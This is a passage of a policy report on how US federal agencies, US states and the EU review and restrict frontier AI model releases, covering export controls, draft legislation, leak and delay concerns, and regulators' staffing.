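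It has influence because it is good at testing. Those experts praised it for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering unusually high pay for government and recruiting faster. It also sees findings from several companies, including the full set of attacks from the Gray Swan competition, so it is better placed than any developer to notice when an attack on one company's model also threatens another's.

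### Federal reviews and export controls

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the US government their red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later executive order provides for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, but gives nobody the power to block the launch if the results are bad.

The White House has not published its evaluation framework, so a developer can't check in advance whether its model would pass. Other companies can't run the same tests, and the public can't tell whether officials treat all developers the same. Some test questions should stay secret, but the government could publish the dangers it tests for and the results that would concern officials.

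Officials have had more influence than the voluntary review suggests. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. A company may find such a request hard to refuse when the government can hurt its business in other ways.

The 18-day export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show that the US government can quickly remove a model from the market even without an AI safety law. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, especially abroad, and can also cover foreign nationals inside the country. A company with millions of online customers can't easily check everyone's nationality, which may explain why export controls could take a model offline for everyone.

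These controls are a poor substitute for a safety rule. They are designed to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so the government can impose or lift them without deciding whether a model's safeguards work. They also did not limit use inside Anthropic, and restricting one company's products gives its competitors an advantage.

Congress could replace these improvised measures with a law. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to report accidents to CAISI and accept audits by organisations that CAISI licenses, with penalties of $1 million per violation. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but would not override Illinois's SB 315. As of June, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not formally introduced it.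 Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills by mid-September. None that would give the government a general power to stop a release appears to have become law by early December. The Schiff–Banks antitrust bill would only permit companies to coordinate delays to releases.

### Leaks, delay, politics and expertise

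Developers worry that reports to regulators will leak. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the federal draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that going without the auditors would be riskier. The risk from a leak depends on what the government collects. A thief would learn little from California's four-item incident report. The EU's Model Reports are much more sensitive because they include test outputs, training methods and plans for the next six months. The AI Office could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive parts on the company's own systems, since the code already allows companies to provide access through a secure channel.

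California, New York, Illinois and the EU all currently let a developer launch a model without waiting for permission, so delay is a smaller problem than it may seem. A 30-day review can delay a release unless the government tests the model while the company is still working on its safeguards. To do that, the government has to accept an unfinished version, as the institutes did with o1, and quickly repeat the most important tests on the final one.

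The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss, because an administration that can take a model offline could punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. It is unclear whether this happened in the summer of 2026, because the Trump administration restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI, though by different means and for different lengths of time. The best protection is a published standard, a hearing and an appeal to a court. The EU provides more of this protection than the US. The Commission must show a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

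EU enforcement can be unfair to companies that disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic face inquiries over incidents they disclosed themselves, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this won't reassure a company that expects a fine. The Commission could reduce the penalty when a company discloses an incident promptly and penalise concealment more heavily.

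Regulators also have few technical staff. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before its new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. They also warned that the staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow where AI was heading. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the federal draft is "just words on paper" without enough federal workers.

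Governments can make up for some of this by using outsiders. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model, and Illinois relies on private auditors. But companies will hire the Illinois auditors themselves, whereas the EU code bars outside evaluators from depending financially on the developer. Officials also have to understand the results well enough to act on them, and may have only a few days to decide before a launch.
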